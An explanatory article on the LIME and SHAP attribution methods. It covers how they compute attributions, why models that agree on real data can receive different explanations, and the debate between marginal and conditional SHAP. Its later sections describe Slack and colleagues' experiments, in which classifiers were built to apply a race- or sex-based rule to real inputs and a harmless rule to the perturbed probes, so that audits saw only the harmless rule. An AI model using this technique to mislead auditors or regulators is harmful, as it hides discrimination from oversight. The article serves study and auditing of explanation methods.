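# Training models to produce prescribed LIME or SHAP explanations, and whether optimising an explanation metric makes explanations faithful

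## What LIME and SHAP compute and what a faithful explanation is

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. Each assigns every input feature, such as an applicant's income or the length of her credit history, a number called an attribution, which estimates how much that feature contributed to the decision. A separate program computes these post hoc explanations after training, using only the model's outputs on inputs the program chooses. Both methods therefore work on models too complicated for anyone to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

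Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant a loan. The applicant wants to know why, and in the United States creditors must list their principal reasons for a refusal in a notice, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If the refusal was a mistake, the model's developer wants to find the feature that caused it. An auditor wants to know whether the decision rests on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the lender may not lawfully or fairly use. For regulators, the concern is broader than a single decision. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, treats explainability as essential for accountability, legal compliance and consumer trust.

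In practice, developers have been the main readers of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that engineers and data scientists mostly use explanations of single decisions to audit models before release, and that organisations rarely show them to the people the decisions affect.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole can still behave simply near a single input. It fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the complex model's outputs near that input, and the surrogate serves as the explanation.

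LIME first creates perturbed inputs by altering the real one. It removes words from a text, greys out patches of an image, or changes feature values in a loan application. It then runs the model on each perturbed input and records the output, giving more weight to outputs from inputs that are closer to the real one. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate to the weighted outputs, allowing only a few features to have nonzero coefficients, and uses these coefficients as the attributions.

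In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the real input, $z$ a perturbed input, and $z'$ the same perturbed input in the simplified form that the surrogate takes. $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, which in the original version falls off exponentially with squared distance. The sum adds up the squared errors, each weighted by closeness, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the surrogate at $K$ features by setting the penalty to zero up to that size and to infinity beyond it. Finding the exact minimum under this cap is intractable, so LIME approximates it by choosing $K$ features with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fitting those $K$ by least squares.

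Suppose the lender's model computes a refusal score of 0.6 × income + 0.4 × group, where income is 1 for a low earner and 0 otherwise, and group is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 otherwise. The applicant has a 1 on both, so her score is 1. Because the model is linear, LIME recovers its coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly when allowed two features. With $K=1$, it keeps income, the stronger feature, and drops group, provided the two vary equally in the perturbed inputs. Without any tampering, the limit on features has left the auditor with an explanation that omits the protected attribute, even though the decision partly depended on it.

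LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high weight to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A developer could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure, but would know what to fix after seeing the attributions.

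The LIME paper also describes two limits of the method. A surrogate that can only switch image patches on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". And if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The paper suggests estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate. This is a measure of fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters because LIME uses perturbed inputs, which can look quite unlike realistic inputs, the kind the model receives in use.

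### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley gave a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP takes the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

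$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if we reveal the features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature $i$ makes over all possible orders.

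This average is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of these properties: the values add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's values are added too.

The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent, and a loan model cannot score an applicant with no income entry. SHAP fills in absent features from background data, a set of reference cases that usually comes from the training set. The features in $S$ keep the applicant's values, the others take their values from each reference case in turn, and $v(S)$ is the average output. However, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output among cases that share the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and they derive the background-data version by assuming that the features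 are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only under that assumption, and that real features are seldom independent.

In the lending example, if both features average 0.5 in the background data, the score with nothing known is 0.5. Revealing income alone raises it to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, revealing group alone raises it to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and revealing both raises it to 1. Income adds 0.3 whether it is revealed first (0.8 − 0.5) or second (1 − 0.7), so its attribution is 0.3. Group adds 0.2 either way. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its background mean, here 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) for income and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) for group.

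The two attributions sum to 0.5, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the average score of 0.5. This property is local accuracy:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the model's average output over the background data. LIME gave 0.6 and 0.4 for the same decision, and neither method has made an error. LIME's coefficients are slopes, the change in score per unit of a feature, and SHAP's attributions are shares of the gap between this applicant and the average one.

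Local accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is right. SHAP satisfies it by construction, and so would an explanation that gave 0.5 to income and nothing to group. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reports the leftover error in SHAP's sum and the fit of LIME's surrogate, but counts neither as a validity check.

An attribution also depends on the reference case, which comes from the background data. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the reference case, each gets half the credit. If the first is already 1 in the reference case and the second is 0, the second gets all the credit. The model and its output are the same in both calculations, and both attributions are correct for their reference cases. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its background data.

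With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and estimates all the attributions at once, using a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write both methods as one objective, a weighted squared error plus a penalty, with different choices for the weights and the penalty. LIME's choices are heuristic. Kernel SHAP drops the penalty and takes its weights from the Shapley formula, so that nearly empty and nearly complete subsets count most. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, so anything that exploits this is a potential problem for both.

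### Faithful, plausible, stable, favourable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's decision depended on. Shanklin and colleagues describe this in terms of the model's behaviour on a particular input, while *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) refers to the reasoning process behind the prediction. Behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning, but in both descriptions faithfulness depends on how the explanation relates to the model, not on what the reader thinks of it.

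An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions, because a silly-looking explanation warns them not to trust a bad output, but the highlighted text played no part in producing the output. The newsgroup classifier is the opposite case, since its attributions were valuable because no sensible person would have accepted them as reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who relies on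 a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model that predicts reoffending.

Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. An explanation can be stable without being faithful, although many researchers treat stability as a sign of faithfulness because they assume that similar decisions have similar grounds. A program that returned "income" for every applicant would be perfectly stable but would ignore the model. A faithful method can also be unstable. If a lender's model judges applicants under 25 on their savings and everyone else on their income, a faithful method would explain the refusals of a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old differently, even if they were born only weeks apart.

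LIME and SHAP explanations also vary between runs on the same input, because both methods rely on random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this uncertainty in LIME. Patel measured this variation in both methods for 120 people from a census dataset, using 5,000 perturbed inputs for each LIME explanation and 1,500 sampled subsets with 40 background cases for each SHAP explanation. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, though the comparison did not give the two methods equal computation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, but warned that no method can be expected to be the most stable on every dataset and model.

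Patel's main experiment separates stability from fidelity. He froze a trained model and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class but had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age, meaning one that exceeded nearly all of the variation between repeated runs. The ranking of features by importance hardly changed. Some of the change in the attributions may well be correct, since the model was receiving different ages. LIME's results are more telling. Its attributions changed while the fit of its surrogate stayed almost constant, so a stable fidelity score does not show that an explanation is stable.

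Finally, an explanation may be favourable, meaning that it makes the model look fair by giving protected attributes little or no weight. In the lending example the faithful explanation is unfavourable, because group accounted for 0.2 of the score. Slack and colleagues showed that a heavily biased classifier can have LIME and SHAP explanations that are favourable but unfaithful. If the model ignores group but uses a proxy feature, a permitted feature such as postcode that carries information about group, then a faithful attribution for group is zero. That explanation is accurate and favourable, but the lender may still be refusing one group far more often than another.

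Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare against. Fidelity is one attempt to measure it, and comprehensiveness and infidelity are two others. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the features an explanation ranks highest are deleted. Infidelity measures the mismatch between the attributions and the actual changes in output under perturbation, so lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

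The lending example shows how. Suppose explanation A gives income 0.3 and group 0.2, as SHAP did, and explanation B gives income 0.5 and group 0.55. Deleting A's top feature, income, lowers the score by 0.6, while deleting B's top feature, group, lowers it by only 0.4, so A scores better on comprehensiveness. Infidelity can be tested by switching each feature from 1 to 0 separately, which lowers the score by 0.6 for income and 0.4 for group. A's attributions miss these drops by 0.3 and 0.2, an average squared error of 0.065, while B's miss by 0.1 and 0.15, an average of about 0.016. B therefore scores better on infidelity, even though it ranks the two features in the wrong order. A scores worse because its numbers, which are exactly right as a comparison with the average applicant, are tested here against a comparison with zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure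 is not neutral, and that whoever chooses must justify the choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Faithfulness is still a meaningful concept. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. That seems right, but in practice people can only optimise what they can measure, which is the attributions themselves and imperfect scores for their quality.

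A lender with something to hide would be satisfied with LIME or SHAP scores that look favourable. Can it train a model to produce them while keeping the model's decisions nearly the same? A lender acting in good faith might instead train the model, or adjust the explanation, to do well on fidelity or stability. Does this make the explanation more faithful, or does it only improve the score?

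## Why identical decisions can have different explanations

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the known outcomes of past cases. This largely determines what the model does on realistic inputs, but it has much less influence on inputs that never occur, because the past cases include none of them. To explain a decision, LIME and SHAP run the model on many such inputs. Two models can therefore make the same decision in every real case and still have different explanations.

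Combining ordinary values can easily produce an impossible input by accident. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses census data to show that SHAP can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband" when it fills in absent features. Patel mentions a 17-year-old with a doctorate as another example.

### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose a dataset has two binary features, a and b, which are always equal. The only real cases are (0,0) and (1,1), and they are equally common. Model 1 returns a and model 2 returns b, so no test on real cases can distinguish them.

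To explain the output for (1,1), SHAP takes the two real cases as background data and computes the average output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Inputs SHAP tries | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

For model 1, revealing a adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and revealing b adds nothing, so the SHAP attributions are 0.5 for a and 0 for b. For model 2, they are 0 for a and 0.5 for b. The whole difference comes from the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. LIME behaves the same way if it switches a and b independently. Its surrogate has slopes of 1 for a and 0 for b in model 1, and 0 for a and 1 for b in model 2.

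Now suppose a is a protected attribute and b is a proxy for it. A lender using model 1 and a lender using model 2 refuse the same people, but only the first lender's explanation gives any weight to the protected attribute.

Infinitely many other models give the same outputs on real cases, because any score of the form $w_a a + w_b b$ does so if its weights sum to 1. SHAP's attributions at (1,1) are $w_a/2$ and $w_b/2$, so weights of 3 and −2 give attributions of 1.5 and −1. These still sum to 0.5, because local accuracy requires the attributions to total the score for this case minus the average score, and both are computed from real inputs. The outputs on real cases therefore determine the total but not how it is divided between a and b.

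Choices unrelated to explanation can affect which of these models a developer gets. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two common ways of fitting a linear model. The lasso tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, while the elastic net, which adds a second penalty on large weights, spreads the weight over the group. SHAP's attributions follow the weights, so the choice of penalty changes the explanation.

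*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalises this. If $d$ underlying quantities generate $n$ features with almost no noise, the features must satisfy $n-d$ equations, each of which sets some expression to zero. Adding any multiple of one of these expressions to any of the model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its outputs on real data. In the example, the only equation is $b-a=0$, and adding $b-a$ to $a$ turns model 1 into model 2. There are $n(n-d)$ ways to pair an expression with an input, which is 300 for 20 features generated by 5 underlying quantities.

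### A feature that affects no real decision

The same problem can occur in a sensible model that nobody designed to mislead. Suppose a lender holds two records, a and b, of whether an applicant has defaulted before, and a weaker indicator z that is independent of both. As a safeguard, the model returns a when a and b agree and z when they conflict, which is a majority vote of the three features. In the data the two records never conflict, so no real decision depends on z.

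The four real combinations, all equally common, are (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). With these as background data, SHAP computes the following averages for the input (1,1,1):

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| z | 1/2 |
| a | 3/4 |
| b | 3/4 |
| any two, or all three | 1 |

The value of 3/4 comes from unreal inputs. SHAP fixes a at 1 and takes b and z from the four background cases, which produces two inputs where b is 0. For those two, the model returns z, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. It returns 1 for the other two inputs, so the average is 3/4.

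Three features can be revealed in six orders. Revealing z adds 1/4 when it comes second, after a or after b, and nothing otherwise. Its attribution is therefore (1/4 + 1/4)/6 = 1/12. The attributions for a and b are 5/24 each, and the three sum to 1/2, as local accuracy requires. These figures have no sampling error, since SHAP can evaluate every subset exactly.

For the applicant (1,1,0), the same calculation gives z an attribution of −1/12. The two applicants differ only in z and receive the same output, yet z appears to have raised one score and lowered the other. Both attributions are correct in a narrow sense, because the model's formula contains z, but they would mislead a reader who wants to know why the lender refused these applicants.

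Frye and colleagues found errors of this kind in a larger experiment where the correct explanation was known. They generated datasets of 10,000 points, each with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden binary value. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features reflected the opposite value. The detectors they trained classified every point correctly, and the correct explanation of an outlier was that its first five features were inconsistent with the rest. SHAP, which drew absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, failed to rank those five highest in about a quarter of explanations at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. By mixing features from different points, SHAP had created new outliers, which the detector also flagged.

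The same problem affects methods that rank features for a whole model by shuffling their values between cases. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) attribute the flaws of unrestricted shuffling to extrapolation, meaning that the shuffled inputs lie outside the model's training data. They propose ways to restrict the shuffling.

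### Marginal and conditional SHAP

One response is to stop asking the model about impossible inputs. The version of SHAP in the examples above is marginal SHAP, which draws absent features from the background data whatever the known features are. Conditional SHAP fills in absent features only with values that fit the known ones. For an input $x$, a set $S$ of known features and the set $\bar S$ of absent ones, the two versions compute

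$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $X$ is a random real case. The Shapley formula then divides the credit in the same way for both.

In the first example, if a is 1, b must be 1 as well, so revealing either feature first raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and then revealing the other adds nothing. Each feature adds 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, so its contribution averages 0.25. In the majority vote, z adds nothing in any order, because a and b never conflict.

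| Model and input | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 at (1,1) | a 0.5, b 0 | a 0.25, b 0.25 |
| Model 2 at (1,1) | a 0, b 0.5 | a 0.25, b 0.25 |
| Majority vote at (1,1,1) | a 5/24, b 5/24, z 1/12 | a 1/4, b 1/4, z 0 |

Frye and colleagues point out that conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models whose outputs match on the data, because it evaluates them only there. But it also gives b credit in model 1, which doesn't use b.

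Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why this does not break the Shapley rule that a feature which never changes the output gets zero. The rule applies to the function $v$, which scores sets of known features, and not to the model $f$. Under the conditional version, revealing b changes $v$ because b carries information about a. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude more broadly that Shapley's proof cannot show that any particular version of SHAP is the right one. The proof shows that only one way of assigning credit has the desired properties once someone has chosen $v$, but it does not determine which $v$ to choose.

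### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal SHAP is right in principle, and that Lundberg and Lee were mistaken to treat it as an approximation to the conditional version. Their argument separates an applicant's real characteristics from the entries that the program receives. Two characteristics may always go together in the world, but someone could still type 1 in one field and 0 in the other. The entries cause the output. To measure the effect of one cause, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they usually are, which in the notation of causal inference is

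$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is marginal SHAP's $v(S)$. The argument requires no knowledge of how the characteristics cause one another in the world, since it concerns only the program. It also implies that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately are going in the wrong direction.

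Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP because it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. If one of those seven had been a protected attribute, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the model used it.

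Frye and colleagues reply that marginal SHAP is a poor way to learn even how a model uses its features, because it tests the model on inputs unlike any it has learned from, where a neural network can behave unpredictably. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) similarly argues that a model could match the true relationship perfectly on all real data and still have marginal attributions far from those of the true relationship. Frye and colleagues also worry that marginal SHAP can hide a model's use of a protected attribute. A model can stop reading the attribute and reconstruct it from other features without changing its decisions, and marginal SHAP will then give the attribute zero.

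Both sides seem to me to be partly right, and neither marginal nor conditional SHAP can replace the other. Suppose b is the protected attribute in the first example, so that model 1 reads only the proxy feature. Marginal SHAP gives b a value of zero, which correctly reflects that the model doesn't read b. Conditional SHAP gives b a value of 0.25, which reflects that the model's decisions correlate with group membership.

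Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they offer an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set the top features to their average values one after another, up to ten. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change in score from setting that feature to its average. Still, an applicant seeking a loan from this lender needs to know which entries change this model's prediction.

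The second experiment used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by their attributions. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist would rather have credit spread over all the informative genes, regardless of which of several correlated genes the lasso happened to keep.

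I think the main question is whether the explanation should describe the model or the information in the data. Frye and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can shift towards describing the data. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ approaches the probability of the outcome given the known features, which does not depend on the model. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten features, and measuring how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of a single fixed model. They count this as a strength, and for some purposes it is, but it means that conditional SHAP gives little information about which features a particular model uses.

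Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use can still help with fairness. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP credited body mass index because it correlates with the features the model used. The same calculation could reveal that a lender's model tracks a protected attribute the lender has removed, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxy features.

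Conditional SHAP can also explain identical decisions differently when redundant features are present. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that when $m-1$ redundant features carry the same information as a feature the model uses, conditional SHAP divides that feature's attribution by $m$. In the first example, $m$ is 2, and the attribution for a falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With ten identical columns, it would be 0.05. The study tested this on fixed malware detectors by adding redundant features. Attribution moved away from the features the detectors used, closely matching the predicted $1/m$, while the detectors' performance stayed exactly the same. Anyone who chooses which columns enter the calculation therefore has some control over the explanation.

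Conditional SHAP is also difficult to use in practice, because it needs the distribution of the absent features for every possible set of known ones, and real datasets are rarely large enough to show this directly. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, revealing any one feature singles her out. The first feature revealed gets all the credit, and after averaging over the orders every feature has the same attribution, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal. Frye and colleagues instead trained a second model to generate plausible values for the absent features. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors than marginal SHAP in their outlier experiment, but that experiment used the exact distribution of the data,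 not an estimate. If an estimated distribution produces some unreal inputs, two models that agree on real cases can again have different explanations.

Some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* restricts interventions to the region where data occur. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) bases its axioms on both the model and the data distribution, and requires zero attribution only for a feature that affects neither. In the first example, b affects which cases are likely, so this axiom would not require b's attribution to be zero.

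As of September 2026, the question is still open. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which develops statistical methods for the conditional version, warns against presenting that version as the only defensible one. Readers' preferences are unlikely to settle it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a SHAP variant that draws each absent feature separately, and so creates even more impossible inputs than marginal SHAP.

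### Gradients and the directions that leave the data

Many explanations of neural networks use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input value. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that a model can match another's outputs on real data and still produce almost any explanation of this kind.

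If a and b can take any numerical value but remain equal, the realistic inputs form the line $a=b$ in a plane. Training data only show how the output changes along this line, where both features rise together, and not across it, where one rises and the other falls. The gradients of model 1, (1,0), and model 2, (0,1), have the same component along the line and opposite components across it.

In general, suppose inputs have $D$ features, but the realistic ones lie on a surface with only $d$ dimensions. At any point on the surface there are $d$ directions that stay on it and $D-d$ that leave it. Anders and colleagues show that for any classifier $g$ and any target explanation $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that agrees with $g$ everywhere on the surface and whose gradient explanation $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

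$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_{\tilde g,i}(x)-h^t_i(x)\bigr)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

at every realistic input $x$.

The proof first shows that a smooth function on the surface can extend to the whole space with any chosen slopes in the $D-d$ directions that leave the surface. The slopes in those directions can therefore match the target exactly. The slopes in the other $d$ directions are fixed, but if the explanations are rescaled so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each squared error is at most 1. The mean squared error over all $D$ directions is then at most $d/D$. For an image with 1,000 pixels and 50 realistic directions of variation, the bound is 0.05.

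The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface and that $d$ is far smaller than $D$. Anders and colleagues expect this to hold widely in machine learning, which is plausible for images but less obviously true of a lender's table. With 20 features and 15 realistic directions, the bound is 0.75, which guarantees very little. The theorem also shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Ordinary training might never produce one, although Anders and colleagues did train image classifiers towards explanations they chose.

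The theorem covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that assigns credit to inputs by working backwards through a network. It does not cover LIME or SHAP. The methods it covers depend on the model's behaviour immediately around a realistic input, whereas LIME and SHAP compare outputs at inputs some distance apart. A classifier could have very strange gradients at realistic inputs but normal ones a tiny distance away, and its LIME and SHAP explanations might hardly change.

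SHAP's attributions also cannot match an arbitrary target, because their sum is fixed. If the features are independent, combining values from different real cases produces only realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all the data must have the same marginal explanation too. How much freedom a model's maker has over its SHAP attributions therefore depends on how strongly the features depend on each other. The geometric argument of Anders and colleagues makes the weakness of LIME and SHAP unsurprising, but it concerns gradient methods, as does their proposed remedy of projecting explanations onto the directions in which the data vary. Evidence for that weakness has to come from examples like the ones above and from experiments on LIME and SHAP themselves.

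### Rounding ages before the model receives them

Ordinary data preparation can also change explanations much more than decisions. In a controlled test by Patel (2026), rounding people's ages changed many SHAP attributions but few predicted classes.

The model was a random forest of 200 decision trees that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel tested six ways of rounding each age to the midpoint of a band, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, the model received 29.2 as the age of everyone under about 41. Rounding barely affected how well the model ranked people. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of this, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.909 with rounded ones.

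Patel compared how much rounding ages changed each method's attribution for age with how much that attribution varied between repeated runs on exact ages. SHAP's median change after rounding exceeded this variation in all six conditions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's median change exceeded it in only two conditions, both with three bands. Without the repeated runs, Patel could easily have reported an effect on LIME in all six.

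Patel proves that, for SHAP, rounding ages before they enter a frozen model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against background data with rounded ages. SHAP builds each perturbed input by taking every feature from either the person or a reference case, and rounding affects only age, so rounding before or after the mixing gives the same result. Part of the change in SHAP's attributions was therefore correct. The predicted probabilities also changed, although the median shift was at most 0.0052, unlike in the example of models 1 and 2, where the outputs on real cases were identical.

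This equivalence does not hold for LIME, which generates its perturbed inputs from the exact ages and then fits a straight line through a model that now responds to age in steps. LIME's explanations may change less because the line smooths out the steps, or because LIME's random variation hides a real effect. The difference may also arise because SHAP has to distribute every change in the score among the features, while LIME's surrogate can absorb a change in its constant term. Patel could not distinguish between these explanations, so LIME's smaller response is not evidence that it is more faithful.

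He also trained a second forest on rounded ages. It was almost exactly as accurate as the first, scoring 0.913 on the same measure, but SHAP's attribution for age shifted about twice as much as when he rounded ages comparably and kept the model frozen. Because this experiment changed both the model and the inputs, it cannot show which was responsible.

The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model. It also does not isolate the effect of the explanation method, because rounding changes the model's output on some of the inputs the method tries. Patel did not round to mislead anyone, but he cites earlier work in which Hwang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in SHAP and noted that someone could exploit it to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

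## Experiments in which biased classifiers received harmless explanations

In 2020, Slack and colleagues deliberately built biased classifiers to test whether LIME and SHAP explanations would reveal the bias. The classifiers applied a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to perturbed ones, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule. Most later work on the subject repeats or extends this experiment.

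In the experiment's scenario, a company wants to use a biased classifier for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can submit inputs and see the outputs, but they cannot inspect the classifier's internals. They use LIME or SHAP to decide whether it is fit for use, and the company wants to pass that check while keeping the classifier biased.

### Three datasets and a rule based on race or sex

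COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. To study it, the news organisation ProPublica collected a dataset of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51.4% are African-American. The task is to label each defendant high or low risk. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and the task is to predict whether a place's violent crime rate is above the median. Its protected attribute is the percentage of white residents, which ranges from under 3% to over 99%. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men, and the task is to label each one a good or bad customer.

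The starting rule in each case used only the protected attribute. For COMPAS, it labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. A lender or court would be unlikely to adopt such a crude rule, but the researchers could tell for certain when an explanation was wrong, because the correct explanation of every decision was race alone or sex alone.

Slack and colleagues then altered the classifiers to hide the rule. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the harmless rule used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. For German Credit, it used a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of the applicant's income. They held back 10% of each dataset for testing (about 617 defendants, 199 places and 100 applicants) and used standard versions of LIME and SHAP to explain the classifiers' decisions on these cases.

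### Where the protected attribute ranked

Before the alteration, both methods correctly ranked the protected attribute first. The table gives the results afterwards, as percentages of test cases.

| Dataset | LIME: harmless feature ranked first | SHAP: protected attribute no longer first | SHAP, harder variant with two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
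| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

After losing first place in LIME's explanations, the protected attribute appeared in second or third place only about as often as any other irrelevant feature. When there were two harmless features, they took the top two places in nearly every explanation. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42, so an auditor reading the explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier used race.

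The attack was less effective against SHAP. In the example Slack and colleagues show, race kept some of its attribution after the alteration. In the harder variant, race still ranked first for a third of the COMPAS defendants. Slack and colleagues claim in their introduction that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged a protected attribute as important "for any of the test instances", but their SHAP results contradict this. They are more accurate in their conclusion, where they describe LIME as the more vulnerable of the two.

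### Why SHAP was harder to mislead

Slack and colleagues attribute the difference to local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to the score for the case being explained minus the average score. The classifier computes that case's score from the real input using the biased rule, so the rule's effect must appear somewhere in the attributions.

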